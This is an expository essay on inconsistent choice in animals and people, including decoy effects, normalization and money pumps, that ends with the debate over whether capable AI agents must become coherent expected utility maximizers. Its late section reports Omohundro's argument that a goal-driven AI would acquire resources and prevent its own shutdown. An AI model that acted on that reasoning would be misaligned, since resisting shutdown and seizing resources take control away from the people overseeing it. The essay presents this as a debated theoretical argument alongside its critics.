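Normalization in the brain does not always show up in people's choices. *Adaptive Value Normalization in the Prefrontal Cortex Is Reduced by Memory Load* found that people's brain activity adapted to the range of values they encountered, but found no matching adaptation in their choices. Participants chose between only two options at a time, which may have made the test less sensitive than experiments with three.

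A similar effect can arise without a shortage of spikes. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* (Baker, Griffith and Lepora, 2022) models a chooser that gathers evidence until its confidence in one option reaches a threshold. Its probabilities must add up to 1, so if it gives A a 60 percent chance of being the best option and B 40 percent, adding a third option with a 20 percent chance reduces these figures to 48 and 32. The chooser is then further from its threshold and the gap between A and B is narrower, so it will take longer or make more errors. Baker and colleagues also attribute violations of regularity to this mechanism, but that argument is weaker because lower confidence in both A and B does not by itself increase how often either is chosen.

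### Ignoring the weaker feature

Selective integration, another way to cope with noise, can produce full cycles. The chooser compares options one feature at a time and gives less weight to whichever option is worse on that feature. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues studied this mechanism in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* and report that intransitive choices can improve accuracy when noise inside the brain disrupts a decision.

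Suppose option X scores 5 and 4 on two features and option Y scores 3 and 3, for totals of 9 and 6. If the chooser halves the lower score on each feature, the totals become 9 and 3. The gap has doubled, so noise that enters later is less likely to hide it.

The drawback appears when options are close in value:

| Food | Size | Ripeness | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
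| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

With the lower scores halved, B beats A by 5.5 to 4.5, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C, so the chooser's preferences form a cycle. The three foods have equal value, so the chooser loses nothing by picking any of them, and it makes fewer mistakes when the difference in value is large. People with more of this late noise also relied more on selective integration, as one would expect if selective integration helps them cope with the noise.

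### Reversals in a roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, so researchers can trace an inconsistent choice to particular cells. Two teams did this in 2019. Each placed up to a few hundred worms in a dish with drops of attractive odours and counted how many went to each drop.

In the two-to-one reversal described at the start, worms switched from isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl when trimethylthiazole was also present. According to *Irrational behavior in C. elegans*, they switched because trimethylthiazole changed their attraction to isoamyl alcohol but not to diacetyl.

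The same three odours also produced a cycle. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. To check for Condorcet's paradox, the researchers retested the minority that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, and those worms now preferred diacetyl. But among 243 sets of three different chemicals that the researchers could classify with confidence, only 3 percent were fully intransitive.

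*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces part of the cycle to a pair of sensory neurons called AWA. These neurons normally draw the worm towards trimethylthiazole, while other cells weakly drive the worm away. When diacetyl was in the background, AWA responded less to trimethylthiazole and the worms moved away from it. Mutants without AWA's diacetyl receptor were still attracted to trimethylthiazole. The researchers recorded neurons only for this pair of odours, so the cellular evidence is stronger for the cycle than for the two-to-one reversal.

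*Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* (Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, 2019) found that worms usually chose consistently between odours. Inconsistent choices appeared when a third odour affected the neurons that detect the favourite odour but not those that detect its rival. For example, a pair of neurons called AWC detects benzaldehyde, and other neurons detect pyrazine. Adding butanone, which only one of the two AWC neurons detects, made benzaldehyde less attractive relative to pyrazine.

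Their explanation is normalization within each neuron, which can reverse a preference. In a made-up example, odour A has strength 10 and activates two neurons, whose signals the worm averages. Odour B has strength 9 and activates a third neuron. Odour C has strength 5. Each neuron divides an odour's strength by 10 plus the total strength of all the odours it detects.

| | Signal for A | Signal for B |
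|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| C activates one of A's neurons | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| C activates all three neurons | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The order changes only when C interferes with A but not with B. Normalization can reverse a preference in this way, but dividing every option's value by the same number cannot.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with mutants in which both AWC neurons detect butanone. These mutants reversed their preferences at lower concentrations of butanone. When the favourite odour also activated other neurons, so that the affected neuron contributed less to the total signal, they found no consistent violations. The model also correctly predicted a weak violation involving the other AWC neuron, though it was significant only at the highest concentration. Cohen and colleagues chose the model's parameters to reproduce the general pattern rather than fitting them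 to the data, so the model is better at explaining which combinations produce violations than how large those violations are.

Neither study shows that the worms benefit, because the researchers counted worms near odours and did not measure food eaten, survival or offspring. Cohen and colleagues did test one possible benefit. Avoiding benzaldehyde when butanone was present would be sensible if the two together signalled something harmful in the wild. But worms found a mixture of the two more attractive than benzaldehyde alone, so the researchers concluded that the violation was a "bug" and not a "feature".

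They suggest that the inconsistency may be a side effect of something useful, because a worm that detects many odours with a few neurons has to use the same neurons for some of them. They also note that little is known about the worm's life in the wild, where one odour might help predict whether another source of food will last. If it does, redescription could remove the inconsistency, as it did for the foragers whose backup food affected their choices. Without such a link, "benzaldehyde with butanone nearby" is measurably different from plain benzaldehyde, but the difference gives the worm no reason to treat them differently.

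### Optimal design or ordinary error?

*Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman) reviews a growing body of work that treats apparently irrational choices as optimal given limited cognitive resources. Almost any behaviour is optimal under some set of limits, so a researcher who sees a mistake and then assumes limits that make it optimal has not explained much. *Noise and Bias* raises the possibility that some well-known anomalies are just regularities in the noise.

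Making the task easier often reduces the inconsistency. Howes and colleagues cite studies in which decoy effects weakened when people read fuller descriptions of the options or when the options differed more in expected value. This result fits both views, because ordinary errors should also become rarer when a task gets easier.

In an experiment by Jonathan Pettibone, people had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at the options, and decoy effects were weaker when they had less time. If carelessness caused decoy effects, hurrying should have strengthened them. Howes and colleagues can explain the result by assuming that hurrying makes people worse at comparing features, so that the decoy provides less information. But if hurrying mainly made people's estimates of expected value less accurate, their model would predict stronger decoy effects. A proper test would measure the noise in feature comparisons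 and in value estimates separately, then use both to predict the size of the effect.

Researchers could also increase the rewards. Suppose the foods in the normalization example become ten times as valuable, worth 100 and 50 units. The divisor rises from 2 to 15.5, and the chance of a mistake falls only from 7.6 to 3.8 percent. Because each mistake now loses 50 units instead of 5, the average loss grows from 0.4 to 1.9 units per choice. If precision took no more resources than before, a chooser that could adjust its precision would make almost no mistakes. If animals keep making nearly as many mistakes with the larger rewards, either precision now takes more resources or their choice mechanism is fixed and can't adjust.

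Where the noise enters also matters. *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) distinguishes early noise, which affects the brain's information about the options, from late noise, which affects its response to that information. If noise is early and the brain makes the best use of the information it has, its estimates of individual features should be biased in predictable ways. In *Early versus late noise differentially enhances or degrades context-dependent choice*, Shen, Nguyen and colleagues found in simulations that context improves accuracy when noise is early and reduces it when noise is late, then verified both predictions.

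This is consistent with the finding that selective integration helps with late noise, because normalization shrinks the gap between A and B before the noise arrives, while selective integration widens it.

An optimal chooser must also account for its own noise. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports that people's selective weighting adapts to the noise in their decisions. By contrast, *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* attributes people's poor inferences to being unaware of some of their own noise. It compared images that were hard to see with images that were clear but hard to average, both of which cut accuracy by about 12 percent. Someone who overestimates their own accuracy will pay too little attention to a useful decoy.

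The case for optimality is therefore strongest when a model specifies the chooser's goal, the noise it faces and when its inconsistency should disappear. Howes and colleagues come closest to this. There is good evidence that nervous systems use normalization, and a plausible reason why, but much less evidence that it strikes the best possible balance. The worm experiments identify a constraint but don't show whether evolution could have done better.

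### Planted decoys

A decoy is useful to the chooser only if its position is evidence about the other options. Howes and colleagues connect their argument to the Monty Hall problem, where a game-show host opens a losing door and the contestant has to consider how the host picked it. A seller can always find something worse than the product it wants to sell, so a decoy the seller chose is no evidence that the product is good.

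Suppose a seller always places a fruit like D below the worse of A and B. A forager that treats D as a random find will take the worse fruit every time and get 1.33 units on average. If it ignored D and relied on its own comparison of A and B, which is 60 percent accurate, it would get 2.13. Human shoppers are vulnerable to a milder version. In a 1982 experiment, 93 people chose among products such as cars, restaurants and beers, then chose again two weeks later with a decoy added. The share of choices going to the product that beat the decoy rose by nine percentage points.

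To run a money pump, a trader must reverse the forager's preference repeatedly. Suppose the forager holds A and cannot compare it with B at all. The trader reveals D, which is worse than B, and the forager will pay up to 0.67 units to swap A for B. The trader then hides D and reveals E, which is worse than A. A forager that judges each menu afresh will pay 0.67 units to swap back, and the trader can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

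A forager that remembers D will value both fruits equally at this point and refuse. The trader can get another payment, of at most 0.33 units, by revealing a second fruit worse than A. Later payments shrink to 0.20 and then 0.13, and all the payments together can never exceed 2 units. The forager loses even this much only because it falsely believes that the decoys are random.

Normalization with a shared divisor is harder for a trader to exploit, because A is the favourite on every menu. The trader can still profit from random mistakes by repeatedly offering to swap the holder's 10-unit food for a 5-unit one, and can make mistakes more likely by adding options, so the holder's best defence is to stop considering offers.

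Selective integration is easier to exploit because its cycle is systematic. Each swap among the three equally good foods seems to the chooser to be a gain of 1 unit. If it gives up half a unit for each swap, it loses 1.5 units every time it returns to the food it started with. Selective integration can still be worthwhile if traders who exploit the cycle are rare and noisy decisions are common.

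## How strong the animal evidence is

Researchers have reported inconsistent choices in animals from roundworms to people, and Hemingway (2021) adds frogs and fish. According to Hemingway, the conditions that produce these inconsistencies are "still poorly understood". Other animals have passed the same tests, and some of the best-known inconsistencies are smaller or less certain than a list of species suggests.

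### Reported violations

Hunger might explain the results of the hummingbird experiment in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002). They tested 16 wild males on a plate of 18 artificial flowers. The richer flower held 45 microlitres of 30 percent sugar solution, and the other main flower held 15 microlitres at 40 percent. The decoy held 10 microlitres at 35 percent, so it was worse than the second flower in both volume and sweetness, but sweeter than the richer one. They expected the birds, like people, to move towards the option that beat the decoy in both respects.

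The birds' preference shifted the other way. The richer flower received 59 percent of visits without the decoy. With the decoy, it received about 66 percent of the visits to the two main flowers (p = 0.039), which violates the constant-ratio rule. Its share of all visits fell to 54 percent, so the group did not violate regularity.

Bateson and colleagues report that seven birds visited a flower more often when the decoy was added. The increases ranged from 1 to 9 visits per 100, but each bird made only 100 counted visits in each treatment. The difference between two such counts has a standard error of about 7 from chance alone, so none of the seven increases is convincing by itself. Four birds did show a significant change in a different measure, the ratio of visits between the two main flowers. The birds also ranked the flowers by energy in both treatments, so a trader who added and removed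 the decoy could not have reversed their preference.

Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that adding a relatively unattractive third option shifted both species' relative preference towards whichever original option it more closely resembled. Both species violated the constant-ratio rule, but only the jays violated regularity.

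The evidence for cycles is weaker. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* tested 15 bees on artificial flowers that differed in depth and in the amount of sugar water they gave. Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If all 15 had chosen at random, about one would have shown this cycle.

Grey jays came close to a cycle in an experiment that Bateson and colleagues cite. Twelve wild birds chose between raisins at different distances inside a wire tube, making 50 choices for each pair of options.

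| Pair | Average share choosing the first option |
|---|---|
| One raisin at 28 cm or two at 42 cm | 71% |
| Two raisins at 42 cm or three at 56 cm | 82% |
| One raisin at 28 cm or three at 56 cm | 48% |

Under a strict standard called strong stochastic transitivity, a jay that prefers one raisin to two and two to three must prefer one to three at least as strongly as the stronger of those two preferences. The jays failed this standard badly, but they did not clearly complete a cycle. Only five chose three raisins over one more often than not, and none did so significantly after a correction for multiple tests. A trader could exploit even this pattern. A jay might give up a little to swap three raisins for two and a little more to swap two for one, then swap one for three at no charge about half the time.

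The largest shift comes from *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould with no brain. It is a single large cell that creeps towards food and avoids bright light, which damages it. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered it 5 percent oatmeal in the light and 3 percent oatmeal in the dark. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that it had no preference between them. When they added 1 percent oatmeal in the dark, about 80 percent of the moulds went to the 3 percent food and about 20 percent to the food in the light, a large violation of regularity. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* reports the shift in moulds that the experimenters had starved. Since the mould valued the two main foods about equally, it may have lost nothing by switching between them.

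### Animals that chose consistently

In an earlier experiment, hummingbirds choosing between two types of flower preferred the one with steadier amounts of nectar, but when three types were present they switched to the one with intermediate variation. All four birds that faced both kinds of test violated regularity. Bateson (2002), in *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings*, tried to repeat this with eight starlings. Three coloured keys each gave an average of 4 food pellets. One always gave 4, another gave 2 or 8, and the third gave 1 or 10.

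The starlings violated neither transitivity nor regularity. But only 8 of the 24 pairwise comparisons produced a significant preference, and only one bird had a clear preference in all three pairs. An animal with no clear preferences cannot show a clear cycle, so the lack of violations is weak evidence of consistency. The birds also favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when all three keys were available, as the hummingbirds did in the decoy experiment.

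Two later studies give better evidence. In 2013, Kacelnik and two colleagues trained starlings on five options that differed only in the delay before food, or on six that differed only in the probability of food. The birds' choices satisfied strong stochastic transitivity and did not violate IIA. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, gave 15 mice water from automatic dispensers in their home cage. The rewards differed either in volume, from 6 to 22 microlitres, or in probability, from 20 to 80 percent. Each mouse faced every pair and every set of three, and the mice's choices were consistent.

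The options in these two studies differed in only one respect. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, animals had broken the rules only when options differed in more than one respect. An animal choosing among delays never has to weigh one feature against another. Selective integration, for example, cannot produce a cycle with only one feature, because shrinking the lower score leaves the order unchanged. The results from mice and starlings therefore show that inconsistency is not universal, but they don't contradict the results from bees and jays.

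Training can affect choice even when options vary in only one feature. *Context-Dependent Preferences in Starlings* tested seven birds that had learned about options in separate groups. When two options had equal delays, the birds chose the one with the higher rank in its own group 69.7 percent of the time. Delay also affected their choices. When the same option was paired with another top-ranked option that had a shorter delay, they chose it only 19.8 percent of the time.

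The fruit-fly study offers the clearest ranking across many options. Arbuthnott and colleagues let males choose between females from two lines at a time, covering all 45 pairs of ten lines. The males' choices were transitive in 95 percent of the sets of three lines, compared with the 75 percent expected from random choice. The figure was again 95 percent in a repeat with the same strain of males, and 99 percent with males from an unrelated strain.

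Each male chose only once, so the result describes populations, and individual males could still have cyclic preferences. The claim that the males' choices gave them more offspring depends on leaving out one line whose females were very productive but unpopular. When the researchers corrected for how readily females mated, the remaining male preference had no relation to the number of offspring (r = 0.004).

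Related or similar species can also differ in how consistently they choose. Frog-eating bats chose consistently when researchers added a decoy sound, while fruit-eating bats changed their preferences among fruits when the set of available fruits changed. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts slime moulds with colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which in some situations choose a nest without violating IIA.

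### How measurements can mislead

Pooled choices from individuals with fixed rankings cannot violate regularity, but they can easily violate the constant-ratio rule. Suppose 60 of 100 birds always choose A over B and 40 always choose B over A. If a new option C is added and 20 of the birds that chose B prefer it, the counts become 60 for A, 20 for B and 20 for C. The ratio of A to B has doubled, although every bird is consistent. The hummingbird study avoided this problem by comparing each bird with itself.

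A common statistical measure can also create an effect from nothing. In many recent studies of people, researchers use two sets of three options. Both sets contain A and B, but the decoy favours A in one and B in the other. Suppose a participant chooses as follows:

| | A | B | Share going to the favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favours A | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Decoy favours B | 15 | 10 | 40% |

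A gets 60 percent of these choices in both sets, so the decoys made no difference. But a researcher who adds up the choices of the favoured option gets 40 out of 75, or 53 percent, which looks like a small decoy effect. Averaging the favoured option's shares in the two sets, 60 and 40 percent, gives the correct answer of 50 percent. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, show that adding up choices in this way can hide real effects as well as create false ones. They reanalysed data from five published articles and reached conclusions that partly differed from the original ones. Those studies were all of people, but the same error could affect animal studies, because animals too can choose the main options more often in one set than in another.

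Experimenters may also fail to create the kind of decoy they intended. Recent studies of people have found no decoy effect in some settings and reversed effects in others. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, argue that a proper decoy must clearly lose to one main option in a direct comparison but roughly tie with the other. They designed star shapes that met this condition and found the usual effect. Rectangles, which met it only weakly, produced no overall effect when arranged in a triangle.

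The hummingbird decoy probably fails this test. The richer flower supplied about 55 percent more energy per second than the decoy and received three times as many visits when both were present, so it seems the decoy was worse than both main flowers. This could explain why the expected shift did not appear, but not why the birds' preferences shifted in the opposite direction.

Hunger is also a problem when experimenters do not equalize how much the animals eat, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues showed, but it does not always have the expected effect. An optimal animal should accept less danger as its condition improves, yet Waite, one of the jay researchers, reports that a 2007 test found the opposite tendency in grey jays. This weakens the suggestion that jays in the earlier raisin experiment took more risks because they had gathered less food.

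Most of these samples are small, and journals may be more likely to publish a surprising violation than more evidence of consistent choice. The evidence is strong that adding an option can change the relative popularity of the others. It is weaker for regularity violations within individual animals, and weakest for full cycles.

### From a violation to an adaptation

Showing that an animal breaks a rule is only the first step towards showing that the behaviour is adaptive. The second is to build a model in which the best possible forager breaks the same rule. The third is to show that natural selection favoured the behaviour in that species for the reason the model gives.

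In 1997 Houston published a model of a forager that sometimes makes mistakes and whose future gains depend on how often it makes them. Bateson and colleagues explain that this dependence can produce violations of strong stochastic transitivity. The jay experimenter added the danger of the tube to the model, chose plausible values and obtained preferences like those of the birds. The model produced full cycles only when mistakes were much more common. The experimenter did not claim that the jays' choices were adaptive where they lived, and the model alone could not have shown that they were.

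To show that the foraging model of McNamara and colleagues explains a wild animal's choices, researchers would need to measure how long each food stays available and how often it returns. They would also need to show that the animal's preferences change when those patterns change, and that animals with this flexible rule leave more descendants than animals with other feasible rules would.

*Irrational choice and the value of information* goes further than most studies by testing an adaptive explanation against a rival. Starlings often prefer an option that tells them early whether food is coming, even when choosing it loses them food. The adaptive explanation is that early news is useful in the wild, where a bird can leave a search that will fail, but not in the laboratory, where it has to wait. The rival explanation is that the birds failed to learn the probabilities. To test this, six starlings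 chose directly between the signals. When the alternative was a signal followed by food half the time, they chose the good-news signal in 83 to 89 percent of choices and the bad-news signal in only about 4 to 6 percent. They had learned the odds, which supports the adaptive explanation, but the experiment did not measure survival or offspring.

None of the violations described above has met the full standard. Cohen and colleagues tested one possible benefit for their roundworms and found evidence against it. The study that came closest to measuring fitness was about consistent choice in fruit flies.

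### The dispute over Waksberg's model

Even within a model, the winning rule may not be the best possible one. In the Waksberg model, rules that violated regularity beat consistent ones even though current options did not predict later ones. Fawcett and colleagues explain that the optimal rule was missing because none of the competing rules could respond to the forager's energy reserves.

In a made-up example, a bird has two foraging choices left before night and needs 15 units of energy. The safe option gives 5 units, and the risky option gives 0 or 10 with equal odds. A worthless decoy is present at each choice with probability one half, and its presence predicts nothing.

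| Rule | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Always choose the safe option | 0% |
| Always choose the risky option | 25% |
| Choose the risky option only when the decoy is present | 31% |
| Choose the risky option only while more than 5 units are still needed | 50% |

The bird's best chance is to take each option once. The third rule does this half the time by treating the decoy like a coin toss. It beats the first two rules, even though adding the decoy raises the risky option's share of choices from 0 to 100 percent. The last rule ignores the decoy and does much better.

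One defence of the restricted contest is that selection can favour only rules that animals are able to follow, and an animal that could not sense its own reserves could not follow the last rule. Even then, the decoy would have no special value, because a bird that chose the risky option at random two thirds of the time would have a 33 percent chance of surviving. Many animals also do respond to hunger. Fawcett and colleagues therefore ask modellers to show that a rule is optimal over some sufficiently long period before arguing that it would have evolved.

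### Selection of a rule or for its inconsistency

Huneman and Martens sort Darwinian explanations by how directly selection produces the inconsistency. In some cases selection never reaches the best rule. For example, if the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, some of their offspring inherit two copies of the same version, so the whole population can't have the best combination. In these cases, biologists have no reason to expect consistent choice.

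In other cases the inconsistency is a by-product. An animal may use a rule that suited a past environment, such as one where it usually faced two options at a time and never three. Or it may use a rule that takes little time or effort and works well in common situations but fails in rare ones. Huneman and Martens see these as two ends of a continuum, since a situation that was once rare can become common. They also warn that such explanations are easy to invent. A theorist who can decide after the fact which environments were common can make almost any rule look successful.

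In the boldest explanations, selection favours the inconsistency itself. Huneman and Martens examine two, the foraging model of McNamara and colleagues and a model in which a lineage shares the same risks. They answer the first as Gintis does, by redescribing the options. In the second, taking the logarithm of growth no longer restores the expected utility formula when some risks are shared and others fall on individuals separately. Measuring success relative to the rest of the population can restore it, but an animal would then have to adjust its choices to what the others were doing, which Huneman and Martens consider unlikely.

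They conclude that the genuine cases of inconsistency are by-products of selection for other traits, just as the heart's thumping noise is a by-product of selection for pumping blood.

The disagreement about the foraging model is partly about the word "irrational". In that model, a forager gains food by switching its preference when the available options change, so selection would favour the switch itself. Huneman and Martens deny only that the switch is irrational. Their reply to the lineage model is less convincing, because an inherited tendency to choose at random can spread without any animal knowing what the others are doing.

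Experiments could distinguish violations that selection directly favours from those that are by-products. An animal that avoided a violation without using extra resources would do worse in its natural environment if selection favours the violation itself, but at least as well if the violation is a by-product.

### Tests across species and generations

To test the prediction that biases are stronger where food supplies fluctuate more, Fawcett and colleagues call for measuring both the biases and the environments across many species, with a correction for selective reporting. As a precedent, they cite research proposing that differences in diet explain differences in impulsiveness among primates. The comparison between the two kinds of bats is suggestive, but they differ in many ways besides how long their food lasts, so two species are not enough to test the prediction.

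Fawcett and colleagues also suggest experimental evolution in fruit flies, roundworms or other animals with short generations. Researchers could keep some populations where the foods present now are likely to remain, and others where the foods change at random. After many generations, they could test both groups on the same menus. If violations evolved because current options predict later ones, they should be more common in the first group. The researchers would have to raise the tested animals in identical conditions, so that any difference was inherited rather than learned. The fly and worm experiments described above used existing strains, so they did not test this prediction.

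## The argument that capable AI agents will become coherent

Natural selection has not made every animal's choices consistent, but some AI researchers expect stronger optimization to do this for AI agents. They reason that inconsistency wastes things an agent wants, so a capable enough agent will not be inconsistent. Their coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that is not an expected utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies.
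2. Sufficiently capable AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently capable AI agents will be expected utility maximizers.

### Chess robots and fruit traders

Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that advanced AI systems would try to act roughly as economists say a rational agent should. Almost all of them would then protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that most goals require physical and computational resources, and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. For example, more computing power would help a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible, and the robot cannot win if someone switches it off. The argument matters to people who worry about AI risk because such a robot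 has a reason to acquire computers and prevent its own shutdown, even though nobody designed it to do either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, gave the best-known statement of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). It describes the usual money pump and also a trader named Alice who swaps apples and oranges.

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
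| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. She gave 4 apples for each of two oranges and then traded the oranges away, one for 2 apples and the other for 3. Nobody who valued an orange at a fixed number of apples would have made all these trades.

The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants only to save lives. Suppose the administrator spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. Buying the machine instead of the transplant would save two more lives and leave $900,000. An administrator who leaves no such improvement available will act as if saving a life had a fixed price, even without ever thinking of one. (The pattern is only approximate when some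 options are too large for the remaining budget.)

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But a powerful AI agent's remaining inconsistencies might be too subtle for people to find, in which case it could make sense to treat the agent as coherent. This claim is weaker than the argument's conclusion, because it concerns only how the agent would look to us.

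### Three sources of pressure

An agent does not become coherent just because a philosopher can describe a money pump that would work on it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) suggests three ways in which the costs of incoherence could change AI agents:

- An agent might notice that its preferences conflict and change them.
- Its makers, or a process that selects agents for success, might make it more coherent.
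- Coherent agents might outcompete incoherent ones.

Grace illustrates self-reform with an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The assistant then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the extra classes. If the assistant wants its user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it makes such decisions.

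An agent with inconsistent preferences may not correct them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists roughly what has to be true for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must also respond to the loss by becoming more coherent, which it might not do. Suppose an agent considers an apple a fair swap for $1 and also for $2. It can pay $2 for an apple, sell it for $1 and regard both trades as fair. It has lost a dollar, but it could conclude that the loss is fine rather than that one of its prices is wrong.

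Selection can favor coherent agents even if the agents notice nothing. *Agency and Coherence* describes a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Replicators that never undo their own work reach useful situations more reliably than those that keep returning to where they started, so they leave more copies. Once coherent agents are common, they can seek out and exploit incoherent ones, which adds to the pressure toward coherence. According to the post, developers have generally trained AI models alone, without such rivals, which should make this pressure weaker.

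A comment below the post shows that speed can outweigh coherence. Suppose a coherent agent takes 1 unit of time per step, while its rival takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move on 1 percent of steps. If a single incoherent move loses the race, the rival wins only if it makes none. The chance of that over n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which stays above a half for up to 68 steps. With an error rate of 0.1 percent, the rival would be more likely than not to win races of up to 692 steps. Coherence therefore matters more in long tasks than in short ones. The calculation no longer holds if the coherent agent can exploit its rival's mistakes.

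Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still make choices that violate expected utility theory, so the pressure on them cannot have been overwhelming. The same may not hold for AI, because engineers have quickly gotten computers to do things that took evolution far longer. AI Impacts allows that the pressure might often be too weak to make a difference.

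### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that even if the conclusion is true, it predicts nothing by itself. As Grace explains the objection, any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. Take a robot that only twitches on the floor. Write h for everything that has happened so far and a for the robot's next action, and let

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

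By twitching exactly as it does, the robot gets the highest possible score at every step. (Strictly, the function must also give 0 for every later step once the robot departs from its pattern. Otherwise the robot might score more by stopping to charge its battery, so that it could twitch for longer.)

This robot is an expected utility maximizer, but it will not gather resources or resist shutdown. The coherence argument alone therefore cannot establish that capable agents will be dangerous. Shah's point also weakens money pump arguments. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where they started with less money, but they may have wanted a trip to Paris.

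Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), broadly agrees with Shah. In the standard theory, coherence is a property of an agent's preferences at a single point in time. An observer, however, sees choices made at different times, and the agent's preferences could have changed in between. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's definitions but still endorsed its main point.

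*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One of Grace's two reasons to expect this connection is that Shah's objection concerns what is logically possible, while predicting AI requires knowing what is likely. Pressure towards coherence could make twitching robots rare without making them impossible.

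Grace also argues that coherence depends on what goes on inside an agent as well as on what it does. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Only the second couple has a conflict to resolve, and their car will probably drive off once they resolve it. Similarly, a twitching robot whose internal preferences conflict has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that its twitching maximizes.

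Grace expects agents that resolve such conflicts to end up with similar but more consistent preferences. An agent that sometimes trades 10 blue balls for a red one and sometimes 15 is more likely to settle on always trading 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively, as a company does when it stops rotating among three chief executives with different plans. On this view, becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed.

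This reply works only for agents with something like internal preferences, and Grace admits it is unclear what counts as such a preference. Because an observer can invent preferences to fit any behaviour, the observer needs an independent way to find out which ones the agent really has.

The argument also depends on what capable agents want. An agent that cares about future outcomes, such as how much money it will have, loses by making trades that leave it back where it started with less money, but an agent that cares only about the exact sequence of its own actions may not. Training could make agents care about outcomes. *Agency and Coherence* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky imagines an agent that pays five apples for something, trades it for two oranges the next day and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. If training penalizes such losses, it will make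 the agent's separate decisions fit together better. Shah also thinks that people will probably build goal-directed agents, but that is a prediction about what developers will do, and the theorems do not support it.

### What the theorems prove

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI, disputes the first premise. Writers on AI safety often describe the premise as a theorem, but Thornley argues that it is not among the theorems they cite.

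| Theorem | What it establishes | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems | An agent's choices fit the expected utility formula if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | Neither mentions dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent whose probabilities break the rules will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

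A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose an agent thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads and a 70 percent chance of landing tails. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 if it lands tails. It has then spent $1.30 and will get back $1 however the coin lands. Avoiding such losses is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but an agent whose probabilities do add up to 1 can still have cyclic preferences among pizzas.

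Shah replied with a simple theorem about money pumps. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap and no series of swaps can pump it, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepts this, but an agent can avoid cycles without maximizing expected utility. Other critics complained that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. That definition matters less than the assumption that preferences are complete. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so if an agent's preferences can safely be incomplete, those arguments do not apply to that agent either.

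### Escaping the pump with incomplete preferences

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equal in value. Adding a small bonus to one option can distinguish this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes containing $10 each will choose the first if a dollar is added to it. But if someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave them unable to choose.

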